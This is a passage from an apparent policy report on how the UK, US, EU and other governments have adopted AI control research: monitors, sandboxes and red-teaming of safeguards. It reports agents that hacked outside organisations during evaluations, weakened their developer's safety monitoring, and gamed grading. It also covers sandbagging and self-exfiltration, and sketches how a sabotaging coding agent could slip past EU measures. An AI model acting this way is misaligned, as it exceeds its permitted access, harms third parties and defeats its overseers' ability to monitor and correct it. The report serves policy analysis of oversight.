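The best evidence that AISI's work is being used is its testing of developers' internal monitors. AISI says it is helping Google DeepMind and Anthropic improve their monitors, and that its attacks informed Anthropic's testing of the Claude Mythos Preview model. AISI had published its own evaluation of that model by 20 April 2026, so at least some of this work came before the summer's incidents.

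This is still AISI's account of its own influence, and the scholars in Landry's survey were generous in judging theirs. A developer's statement that it had changed a monitor because of AISI's attacks would be stronger evidence. Such statements exist for safeguards against misuse. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, tests by AISI and its American counterpart led Anthropic to change the design of the filters that stop people from extracting dangerous information. Those filters guard against hostile users, so this does not count as uptake of control, but it shows that a developer will sometimes rebuild a safeguard after a government team has broken it. The same Red Team now does the control tests.

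There is less evidence that other groups use ControlArena. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools, but they do not single out ControlArena. AISI's best-known tool is Inspect, a general framework for testing language models. In both of its 2026 advertisements for control jobs, AISI asks for experience with frameworks like Inspect. It does not mention ControlArena by name in either, although the advertisement for the sub-team lead links to it as past work. Neither the 2025 agenda nor the advertisements name an outside user of ControlArena. Papers from other groups that ran their experiments in ControlArena would show whether it is now widely shared or still used mostly by AISI.

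AISI also runs AI agents, and in 2026 it lost control of some of them during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. The institute had control specialists on staff, but that was evidently not enough to protect its own tests. Its practice did change afterwards, but the incident is enough to explain that without any influence from control research.

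### A new name and a new government

The AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with no visible effect on its control work. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee chair in a letter that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which all concern what people might do with AI rather than disloyal models. But less than a month later AISI was publicly hiring for its control team, and in October 2025 a minister's answer to a parliamentary question still listed "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit.

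The minister gave that answer when asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The minister said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a chatbot in a bank better than an agent inside the company that made it, where there may be no outside user and no obvious regulator.

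Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the new government has given AISI more money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute to spend on testing, research and developing technical standards. Its description of the award does not mention control. AISI's share is about 29% of the £415 million for the package's four security items. The rest goes to biological and cyber defence, which Kyle had emphasised. The new money makes it less likely that the control sub-team will be cut, but it does not guarantee the team a share. The sub-team also depends on a few people. In 2026, AISI was advertising for someone to lead the sub-team, and Irving, one of the sub-team's two senior advisers, was leaving the institute to start a nonprofit, though he would keep an advisory role.

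Parliament has gone further than ministers. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face incident, asking what the government has discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing safety controls, and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The letter does not mention AISI. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British policy. One is the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, and another concerns controls on internal deployment and "enforceable containment". Filling those two gaps would give the Control Red Team the legal backing it lacks, but select committees can only make recommendations. Both documents came after the summer's incidents, which probably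 did more than any research paper to bring the subject to MPs' attention.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The warning came from AISI's two directors, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter also advised that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is better evidence than the speech that AISI takes control seriously, because an institute that had only adopted the term could easily have left out the limitations. Burnham also named control as one of the principles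 for an AI agreement that Britain wants from the G20 group of large economies in 2027, though in a list of diplomatic aims the word may mean little more than keeping people in charge.

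## Have other governments followed?

After Britain, the United States has gone furthest. It has set up a research programme with "AI control" as one of its subjects, and in October 2026 three federal agencies published advice on containing agents that break their operators' rules. But the advice is voluntary, the programme still had no projects running in August, and CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, works mostly on other risks. Other governments have generally recognised loss of control as a risk but done little more.

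Recognition alone is almost no evidence of control research's influence, because it came first. What governments have added since matters more. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration listed "issues of control" among the risks at the frontier of AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, International AI Safety Report 2026). Redwood's founding paper appeared a month later. The United States, China, Japan and every other government discussed below signed the declaration, so all of them had reached level 2 before AI control existed as a field.

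### A single line in the American AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, includes a research programme to "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" among its many tasks for federal agencies. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to attempts to trick or corrupt it. The plan gives the lead to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research.

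The White House wanted the programme because AI models are unpredictable. According to the plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. This is not the control premise, because a model can be unpredictable without working against anyone. The White House could have written "reliable AI" instead of "AI control systems" without changing the rest of the sentence.

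The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, still welcomed the idea and noted that the plan also proposed the three subjects for the government's next national AI research strategy. One of its researchers hoped the work would extend to neglected questions, such as how AI agents interact with one another.

### What DARPA made of it

DARPA took most of a year to turn the sentence into a programme called AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June it published 15 research challenges for universities, five of them under "AI control".

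DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to these challenges, defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is closer to alignment. The first control challenge is effectively alignment research, since it calls for models that pursue what their operators intend and stop to ask when they are unsure. The second concerns records of where a system's parts came from. On their own, these two challenges would suggest that DARPA had adopted the term "control" but not the ideas behind it.

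The third challenge concerns sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. DARPA tells a sandbox's designers to assume "that the agent it contains may not be inherently trustworthy", partly because the goals the agent has learned may differ from what its operators want. This applies the control premise to an agent that the government itself is running. Because checking every action would be too slow, DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions should wait for approval, with monitoring and statistical audits covering the rest. Redwood gives much the same advice on how to use scarce human attention.

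The fourth challenge is to find ways to intervene while an agent is working, such as taking away its tools. The fifth is to develop tests that an agent cannot game by recognizing that it is being tested, and it includes red-teaming for deception. Together, the last three challenges narrowly reach level 3. DARPA's main example of a leak is an agent that passes on secret data "inadvertently", and the sandboxing challenge does not include having testers play an agent that is trying to escape.

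It is unclear whether control research led DARPA to this premise. DARPA presents it as an application of "zero trust", a network security principle under which no user or device is trusted automatically. The guide's only footnote is to the Action Plan. Some of the companies at the workshop may well have brought the idea with them, but the guide contains no traceable link to Redwood. DARPA published the guide before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so it was not a reaction to that incident.

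The projects are small. GovSignals, the firm that runs the programme's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that first-cycle projects were capped at $1.5 million each, with computing budgeted separately. One project at the cap for each of the five control challenges would cost $7.5 million, and only three of those challenges deal with an agent that might be untrustworthy.

By August 2026, 129 institutions had joined the programme's forum, but it had no active projects and no published results. The membership figure is weak evidence of interest in control, because joining commits a university to very little and each may submit only one proposal per cycle, on any of the subjects. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, which limits the role of the groups that originated control ideas. Redwood could take part at most as a member of a university's team. However,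 DARPA expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so an AI company could use a good sandbox design without asking permission.

DARPA revises the challenges every six months, and control remained on the list after the first revision. By November the list in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* had a fourth subject, assurance, and three control challenges. These concern enforcing limits on what an agent may do, checking that people can still steer it when its objectives change, and controlling automated research and development. The third is the closest to the field's original concern with internal use, if DARPA means it to cover AI systems that do AI research. First-cycle awards run for 12 months and applications closed only in the summer, so the programme is unlikely to have finished projects before the second half of 2027. Until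 then, the case for rating it at level 4 rests on its funding and procedures.

The sponsors promote AI Forge as a way of getting more out of AI. In DARPA's launch announcement, an NSF official predicts that it will "propel advancements in AI capabilities". Redwood's case for control was that it would let people use models they could not trust, so this goal is less at odds with control research than it sounds. A military that wants to use such models has a practical reason to keep paying for the safeguards.

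### CAISI's priorities and its October guidance

CAISI has a formal role in AI Forge, but loss of control is not among its official tasks. By October 2026 the government had renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit under the new name. The centre will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It will also compare American models with foreign ones and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. It is supposed to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in systems made by adversaries, including Chinese models, but its tasks for American models centre on capabilities that threaten national security.

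CAISI's recent work fits that description. Notices listed by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, include an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, a joint exercise with AISI, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives its users. On CAISI's own page, the item closest to AI control is a research post about agents that cheat in evaluations.

CAISI has nevertheless helped write the American document that comes closest to AI control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier federal documents used "AI", so a search for "AI control" would miss its central term, "SI control incident".

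In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The agencies exclude cases in which an outsider tricked the agent or planted a backdoor in it. They explain in a footnote that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. Few official documents describe the problem this precisely.

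Several of the practices go beyond recognition:

- Operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".
- They should limit communication between agents, to prevent unauthorised coordination.
- They should pay special attention to any route by which someone could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored.
- They should attack their own control measures before they rely on them.

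None of this depends on why an agent would misbehave. A safeguard that holds against an agent that constantly looks for weaknesses will also provide much of the protection needed against an agent with a hidden aim. It may still fail against one that knows about the monitor and waits for a better moment. The fourth practice, on validating and securing the monitors, comes closest to addressing that. The guidance reaches or nearly reaches level 3, but it is not evidence of level 4 until a developer shows that it has changed something because of the guidance. One of the ten practices is notifying the government, but the guidance contains no penalty for companies that don't.

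The agencies say that they based the practices on existing cybersecurity guidance, chiefly NIST's own. The Action Plan also contributed. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the plan led to a workshop on 14 May, where more than 400 participants discussed harm from the unintended actions of AI systems as well as attacks on those systems. NIST was therefore already considering the subject before the summer. But the October guidance is specifically about training and evaluation, and the Hugging Face hack, which happened during an evaluation, probably explains that focus better than any research paper does.

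A few days later, NSA (2026) announced the guidance but defined a control incident less precisely, as one involving actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. A company that had read only the announcement might reasonably think the definition excluded cases like the two OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened OpenAI's own safety monitoring.

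The new presidential task force is unlikely to take AI control much further. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump announced it on 4 October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, will lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the task force will consult, including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Neither its leadership nor that list suggests that its remit includes control research.

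### Seven other governments

Outside Britain and the United States, one of the more relevant documents comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and wants organisations to get better at detecting and limiting them. It argues that existing frameworks do not adequately cover "uncontrollable abnormal behavior" by AI systems, and that an operator who cannot tell how far a failure has spread may have to shut down far more than necessary. One of its criteria is controllability, meaning containment rather than the mathematical property that engineers study.

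Planning for inevitable incidents resembles planning for a hostile model, because in both cases the planner assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. But a hostile model might adapt to the safeguards, unlike an accident. Japan's institute also starts from the same NIST incident guide that the American agencies used, so the two documents could look alike even if neither drew on control research.

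The table covers Japan and the other six.

| Government | Most relevant step | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The Canadian AI Safety Institute backs the Alignment Project, which funds control research | 2, and part of 4 through a shared fund |
| EU | In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help for its AI Office, with one of six lots on loss of control | 2, with the beginnings of 4 |
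| Japan | Its institute made containment a criterion for handling AI incidents | 2 |
| Singapore | It hosted the meeting behind the 2025 Singapore Consensus and in January 2026 published a governance framework for AI agents | 2 |
| South Korea | Its AI safety institute, opened in November 2024, includes loss of control among the risks it covers | 2 |
| China | A national AI safety framework of September 2025 treats loss of control as a risk to prevent | 2 |
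| Australia | It announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 | 2, through the Bletchley Declaration |

None of these steps requires anyone to accept the control premise. Canada comes closest because it supports the Alignment Project, which funds control research. However, AISI leads that fund, so counting Canada's support separately partly double-counts British uptake.

The EU contracts could matter more because the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, can use tests it buys itself to check what companies tell it. A contractor hired to test for loss of control could measure whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to another server, or could have testers play a hostile model and attack a developer's safeguards. Only the second kind of test would show that the AI Office had accepted the control premise, and the title of the lot does not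 make clear which kind the office wants.

### What the international texts mean by "control"

The 2023 summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under "malfunctions", next to reliability problems. The first edition, in 2025, had drawn a finer distinction between passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them properly. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. Control research is meant to deal with the active kind, so the report clearly reaches level 2.

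The report is linked to control research mainly through the people who worked on it. AISI staff make up much of the secretariat. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Months later, they argued for putting control ahead of alignment. None of the four people who wrote Redwood's 2023 paper is named as a contributor or reviewer.

The report is also weak evidence about any particular government. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, nominated advisers, but the published list does not name the United States. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The forewords by ministers from Britain and India do not mention loss of control.

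The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that scientists from several countries drew up after a meeting in April 2025. They sorted the work into development, assessment and control, which makes the word "control" far more prominent than in most official texts. But they took the term from engineering, where it means keeping a system on course by measuring what it does and correcting it. Their control heading covers monitoring AI systems already in use, the means to intervene, and even efforts to make society more resilient. Much control research would fit under it, but so would a good deal of work unrelated to hostile models. A government could therefore adopt all three headings without accepting the control premise.

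### Is the evidence strong enough to act on?

A government with a small institute has to choose among risks, and it could reasonably give loss of control low priority because the evidence for it is thin. CAISI's phrase "demonstrable risks" implies a similar standard of evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined how thin that evidence is. The review came too late to explain most of the decisions above, but it gives the case for caution a firmer basis.

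The review covers 19 studies and eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. A study rated "insufficient" on any question counted as speculative, whichever way its result pointed. A study with mostly cautionary ratings could support only a weak judgment, and a strong judgment needed mostly good ratings.

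Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The others were reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut the designers did not intend), agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but causes unintended behaviour elsewhere). The two studies of autonomous replication gave opposing results, so that property remained "speculative". Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

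Officials could easily misread these labels. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. Uuk and colleagues say their finding "is not grounds for inaction" and recommend steady investment in testing, because a loss of control might be irreversible while the evidence can be improved. But they also advise regulators with limited resources not to divert them from better-established risks, and a cautious finance ministry may well quote only that advice. The finding carries some extra weight because three of the six reviewers, including the lead, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and had little to gain from this result.

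The strongest reason to discount the review is that it covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025. Incidents in 2026 have since provided some of the realism that the studies lacked. When OpenAI's agents hacked a real company to find out how they were being graded, they showed behavior very like reward hacking outside any artificial setting. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as products of contrived prompts, though it doesn't prove that the agents were scheming.

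The review's finding on situational awareness also seems to conflict with other evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and DARPA asks for tests that account for this ability. The two findings may be compatible, since the review's studies are older and could not separate a model's knowledge of itself from facts it had memorised. Under more generous scoring, the review's judgment could shift to "weakly plausible". If models do recognise tests, some of the review's other reassuring results are weaker evidence, because a model might behave well only during tests.

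Better experiments may not settle the matter either. A fully realistic test of whether a model would escape and copy itself would be dangerous. Responsible researchers will therefore probably never produce the strongest evidence for the worst cases, so a government that waits for it has in effect decided not to act.

Control research depends less on this evidence than most other responses to the risk, because it treats its premise as a working assumption. Weak evidence is therefore a better argument against costly safeguards than against cheap ones. It is also a poor argument against testing, because some tests serve other purposes too. Uuk and colleagues point out that persuasion and autonomous replication also matter for human misuse, so a government that doubts the case for loss of control could still have good reason to pay for tests of those capabilities.

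## What does the EU's Code of Practice ask of developers?

In July 2025 the European Union published a code that asks AI developers to protect unreleased models against hostile insiders, and it counts AI models among those insiders. The drafters therefore accepted the control premise a year before the incidents of 2026, though they never used the term "AI control". The safeguards they listed are thin, and it is unclear how far EU regulators can act on unreleased models.

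### How a voluntary code supports a law

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means harm that could affect the whole European market or society. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article is short, so companies may be unsure how to comply.

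The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, covers Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign the code must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

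Fines are for breaches of the Act, so a signatory that skipped one of the code's measures would not automatically have broken the law, but it would have to persuade the regulator that it had met Article 55 in some other way. The chapter also states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. The safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatures overstates its reach, but most of the leading Western developers have signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might shape what the rest of the world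 expects of frontier developers.

### Reading the clauses

In the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) uses "will" for what signatories commit to do and "e.g." or "examples" to introduce optional material. It defines "including" to mean that whatever follows is the minimum required, so some phrases are more binding than they look. The table separates commitments from optional material in the clauses closest to AI control.

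| Clause | What signatories "will" do | What is only an example |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary and Measure 6.1 | Plan security against insider threats, defined as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with inside access | Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage |
| Appendix 4.4 | Protect against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" | Nothing, though a company may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims |
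| Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | "defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations" |
| Measure 4.1 | Leave a safety margin for doubts about how well the safeguards work | Safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test safeguards, considering how far they "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | Two kinds of attack, fine-tuning and jailbreaking |
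| Measure 7.1 | Report how the model is used, including in the "oversight, and/or evaluation of models" | Nothing |
| Measure 7.5 | Report anything that materially changes the overall risk | A model whose written reasoning has become "less legible by humans" |

The definition of insider threats is the most important of these. It lists a model that steals its own weights alongside senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A signatory has to plan for such a model even without evidence that its own models are hostile. Together with Appendix 4.4, this definition takes the chapter to level 3 of uptake, even though the chapter does not reach level 1.

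### One sandbox and one data check

Appendix 4.4 sets four aims for protection against insiders and lists one measure for each. Signatories will run background checks on staff who could access the model weights and provide training in how to recognise and report insider threats. They will also sandbox models to stop them copying themselves elsewhere, and check training data for signs of tampering to reduce the risk of sabotage.

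A coding agent trying to do harm could get around both measures for models by staying in its sandbox, leaving the training data alone and putting a flaw in the code that trains the next model. None of the four measures involves monitoring the agent's actions or reviewing its changes, two of the three general kinds of safeguard in control research. The third, limiting access, appears only as the sandbox.

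Other parts of the chapter partly fill the gap for stolen weights. Signatories will keep a register of every stored copy, trigger an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, and install software that detects intruders on their networks. These measures would hinder a model trying to leak its weights for the same reasons they would hinder a thief. They would do much less to stop sabotage by an agent that has permission to use the network and change the code.

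The chapter also asks signatories to check that their protection against insiders works, but the method it lists, "periodic personnel integrity testing", tests employees. The appendix does not list the natural equivalent for models, which would be a red team that acts as a hostile model. It does list red-teaming of network and physical access, which a company could extend to its own agents.

An exemption weakens the protection further, because the security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief has little reason to steal a worse model than the free one, but less sense for sabotage, because an agent with access to a company's code can do damage there even if better models are available elsewhere. The drafters put sabotage under a commitment that is otherwise about theft and unauthorised access, and they seem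 to have written the exemption with only those in mind.

A developer may depart from a listed measure if it uses another that achieves the same aim and justifies the choice to the AI Office. It could therefore replace a simple sandbox with a well-tested set of control measures, but it could also argue that something weaker is good enough.

### Who is doing the subverting?

The last of eight examples under Measure 5.1 contains the chapter's clearest description of a control safeguard, defending against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. Samwald and colleagues group it with "other emerging safety mitigations", and signatories are free to ignore it. The binding part of the measure requires robustness against attack, but its examples are both attacks carried out by people. They are fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and jailbreaking, which uses prompts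 to trick a model into breaking its rules.

Measure 4.1 and Appendix 3.3 do not specify who is doing the subverting. A company could argue that both clauses cover only hackers and badly behaved users, and that testing for jailbreaks is therefore enough.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists a model's ability to evade human oversight and its resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources of risk. A signatory assessing the risk that a model evades oversight has to consider subversion by the model when testing whether the safeguards can be subverted. The chapter's measures are also to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

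Signatories must also define measurable tiers of loss-of-control risk, based on a model's capabilities, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must cover capabilities that the current model has not reached. A company therefore has to state in advance what level of capability would require stronger safeguards, though it writes the tiers itself.

Appendix 3.2 treats the model more explicitly as an adversary. It requires signatories to use techniques that minimise the risk of deception during tests, such as "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly so that it seems less dangerous. But the minimum it sets for how hard testers must work to draw out a model's abilities is based on matching the people who might misuse the model and the way customers are expected to use it. Neither is a good guide to what a model might do on its own initiative inside the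 company.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards with "at least state-of-the-art techniques", a phrase that could make the duty stricter over time. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. If having a red team play the hostile model comes to be seen as the best way to test a monitor, the AI Office could argue that a weaker test no longer counts, without anyone amending the code. Control research would then shape a legal obligation unusually directly. That can't happen yet, because even AISI has no settled way to evaluate a monitor, and a company could fairly reply that there is no agreed technique to adopt.

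### Reports that come after the internal use

A signatory sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. Two items in the report are important for control. The signatory must disclose whether it uses one model to monitor another. This matters because the monitor could share the other model's faults or even cooperate with it. The Code also gives less readable written reasoning as an example of a change worth reporting. A monitor that depends on a model's reasoning will catch less if that reasoning becomes harder to read.

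The report must also describe the limitations of each safeguard. One limitation given in the chapter is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. Outside evaluators should get access to the model's reasoning, where it exists, and to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They could use this access to test for dangerous abilities, but to find out whether a hostile model could get past the company's monitoring system, they would also need a copy of that system.

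The deadlines are better suited to products than to internal agents. The full risk assessment is due before the model goes on the market, and the report at about the same time. Until then the company has to run only "lighter-touch" evaluations, at points it chooses. An agent could therefore work on the company's own code for months before the AI Office received a report on it, and control researchers worry about this period. The chapter's security measures do protect unreleased models. Signatories also promise to proceed with the "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, but during those months the company judges its own compliance.

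Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the theft of weights by the model itself, the company must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. This deadline applies whether or not the model is on sale, so a regulator could learn of a dangerous internal agent after it escapes, even if no report had been due before.

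### Who put models on the list of insiders?

The Commission chose nine chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They say they were appointed nine months before the chapter came out, so they started in about October 2024, ten months after Redwood's founding paper. They published three drafts before the final text.

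None of the nine co-wrote Redwood's paper. The best known of them is Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report. The chapter does not credit any clause to a particular person or group. Companies, nonprofits and academics all took part in the process, so the idea of a model as an insider could have come from any of them.

The only outside report the chapter names is a computer security study by RAND, an American research organisation, on how to protect model weights. This fits the content of Appendix 4, where most of the measures would look familiar to a corporate security team. The drafters most likely started from a security checklist and added AI models to its list of possible insider attackers. They may have taken that addition from control research. The repeated use of "subvert" is suggestive, but a shared word isn't enough to trace a link. The chapter's publication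 date, July 2025, is better evidence of researchers' influence, because public alarm about escaped agents cannot explain a chapter published then. Some researchers' worries about disloyal models had clearly reached the drafters by that time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines, according to the Yicai report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (SCL, 2025).

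An amending law known as the AI Omnibus has delayed the Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose models, so it has not weakened the legal backing for the clauses on hostile models.

The office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit, which has to cover every risk in the chapter, had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can buy some help through its testing contracts.

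The AI Office started quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose a systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also set up a secure channel for whistleblowers. For AI control, this may be as useful as the formal powers, because an employee may know that an internal agent has tampered with its monitoring long before a regulator would think to ask.

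Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests covered how companies protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models already in use. The question about security threats could cover Appendix 4.4, but a company could also answer it by describing its defences against human hackers.

Developers must report serious incidents, but the Act does not say clearly how bad an incident must be to count, and OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly in 2026. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack but filed no report on an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents interacted with RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent researchers revealed the May incident in September and accused the agents of looking for ways to exploit a security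 flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

In October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In the same position, AISI could not have required the companies to provide more.

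The agents in these cases were still in testing, which creates a legal difficulty. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market. An order to withdraw or recall a model has little effect if nobody outside the company can use it. The Commission has the stronger argument about developers' duties, because the code's signatories have agreed in writing to manage risk during development. Gori questions what the AI Office can do when signatories fail to manage that risk, and no decision has tested that yet.

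Appendix 4.4 would not have directly addressed the Hugging Face hack either. Its sandboxes are meant to stop a model from copying out its own weights, whereas OpenAI's agents left their test environment to attack somebody else's computers. A sandbox that could stop a model from copying out its weights would probably have helped against such an attack too, but the drafters focused on models that steal or sabotage from inside the company and gave little thought to one that breaks out to attack others. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators should specify which measures they could require after an incident, perhaps including cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

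The European Commission has begun to clarify the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is a detailed guide to Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. A similar guide to Appendix 4.4 would do more for control, because companies cannot tell from the current text how good a sandbox has to be. The Commission is also starting to use the vocabulary of control. In September a spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their "alignment and control" techniques.

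It is harder to tell whether any company has changed its practice because of these clauses. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but a company can do this by describing what it already does. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. The secrecy is partly justified, because a published description of a monitor could help a future model evade it. But it also means that outsiders will probably first learn how seriously companies take the idea of a model as an insider when the AI Office reprimands one of them for ignoring it.

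## What must developers report under American state laws?

California was the first American state to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, and its law covers models that work against the company that made them. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to explain how they deal with a model that gets around oversight, and to report a model that deceives them if the danger is great enough. The law did not cover the first big case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in the summer of 2026. A state official told lawmakers that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

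### Which companies and models California covers

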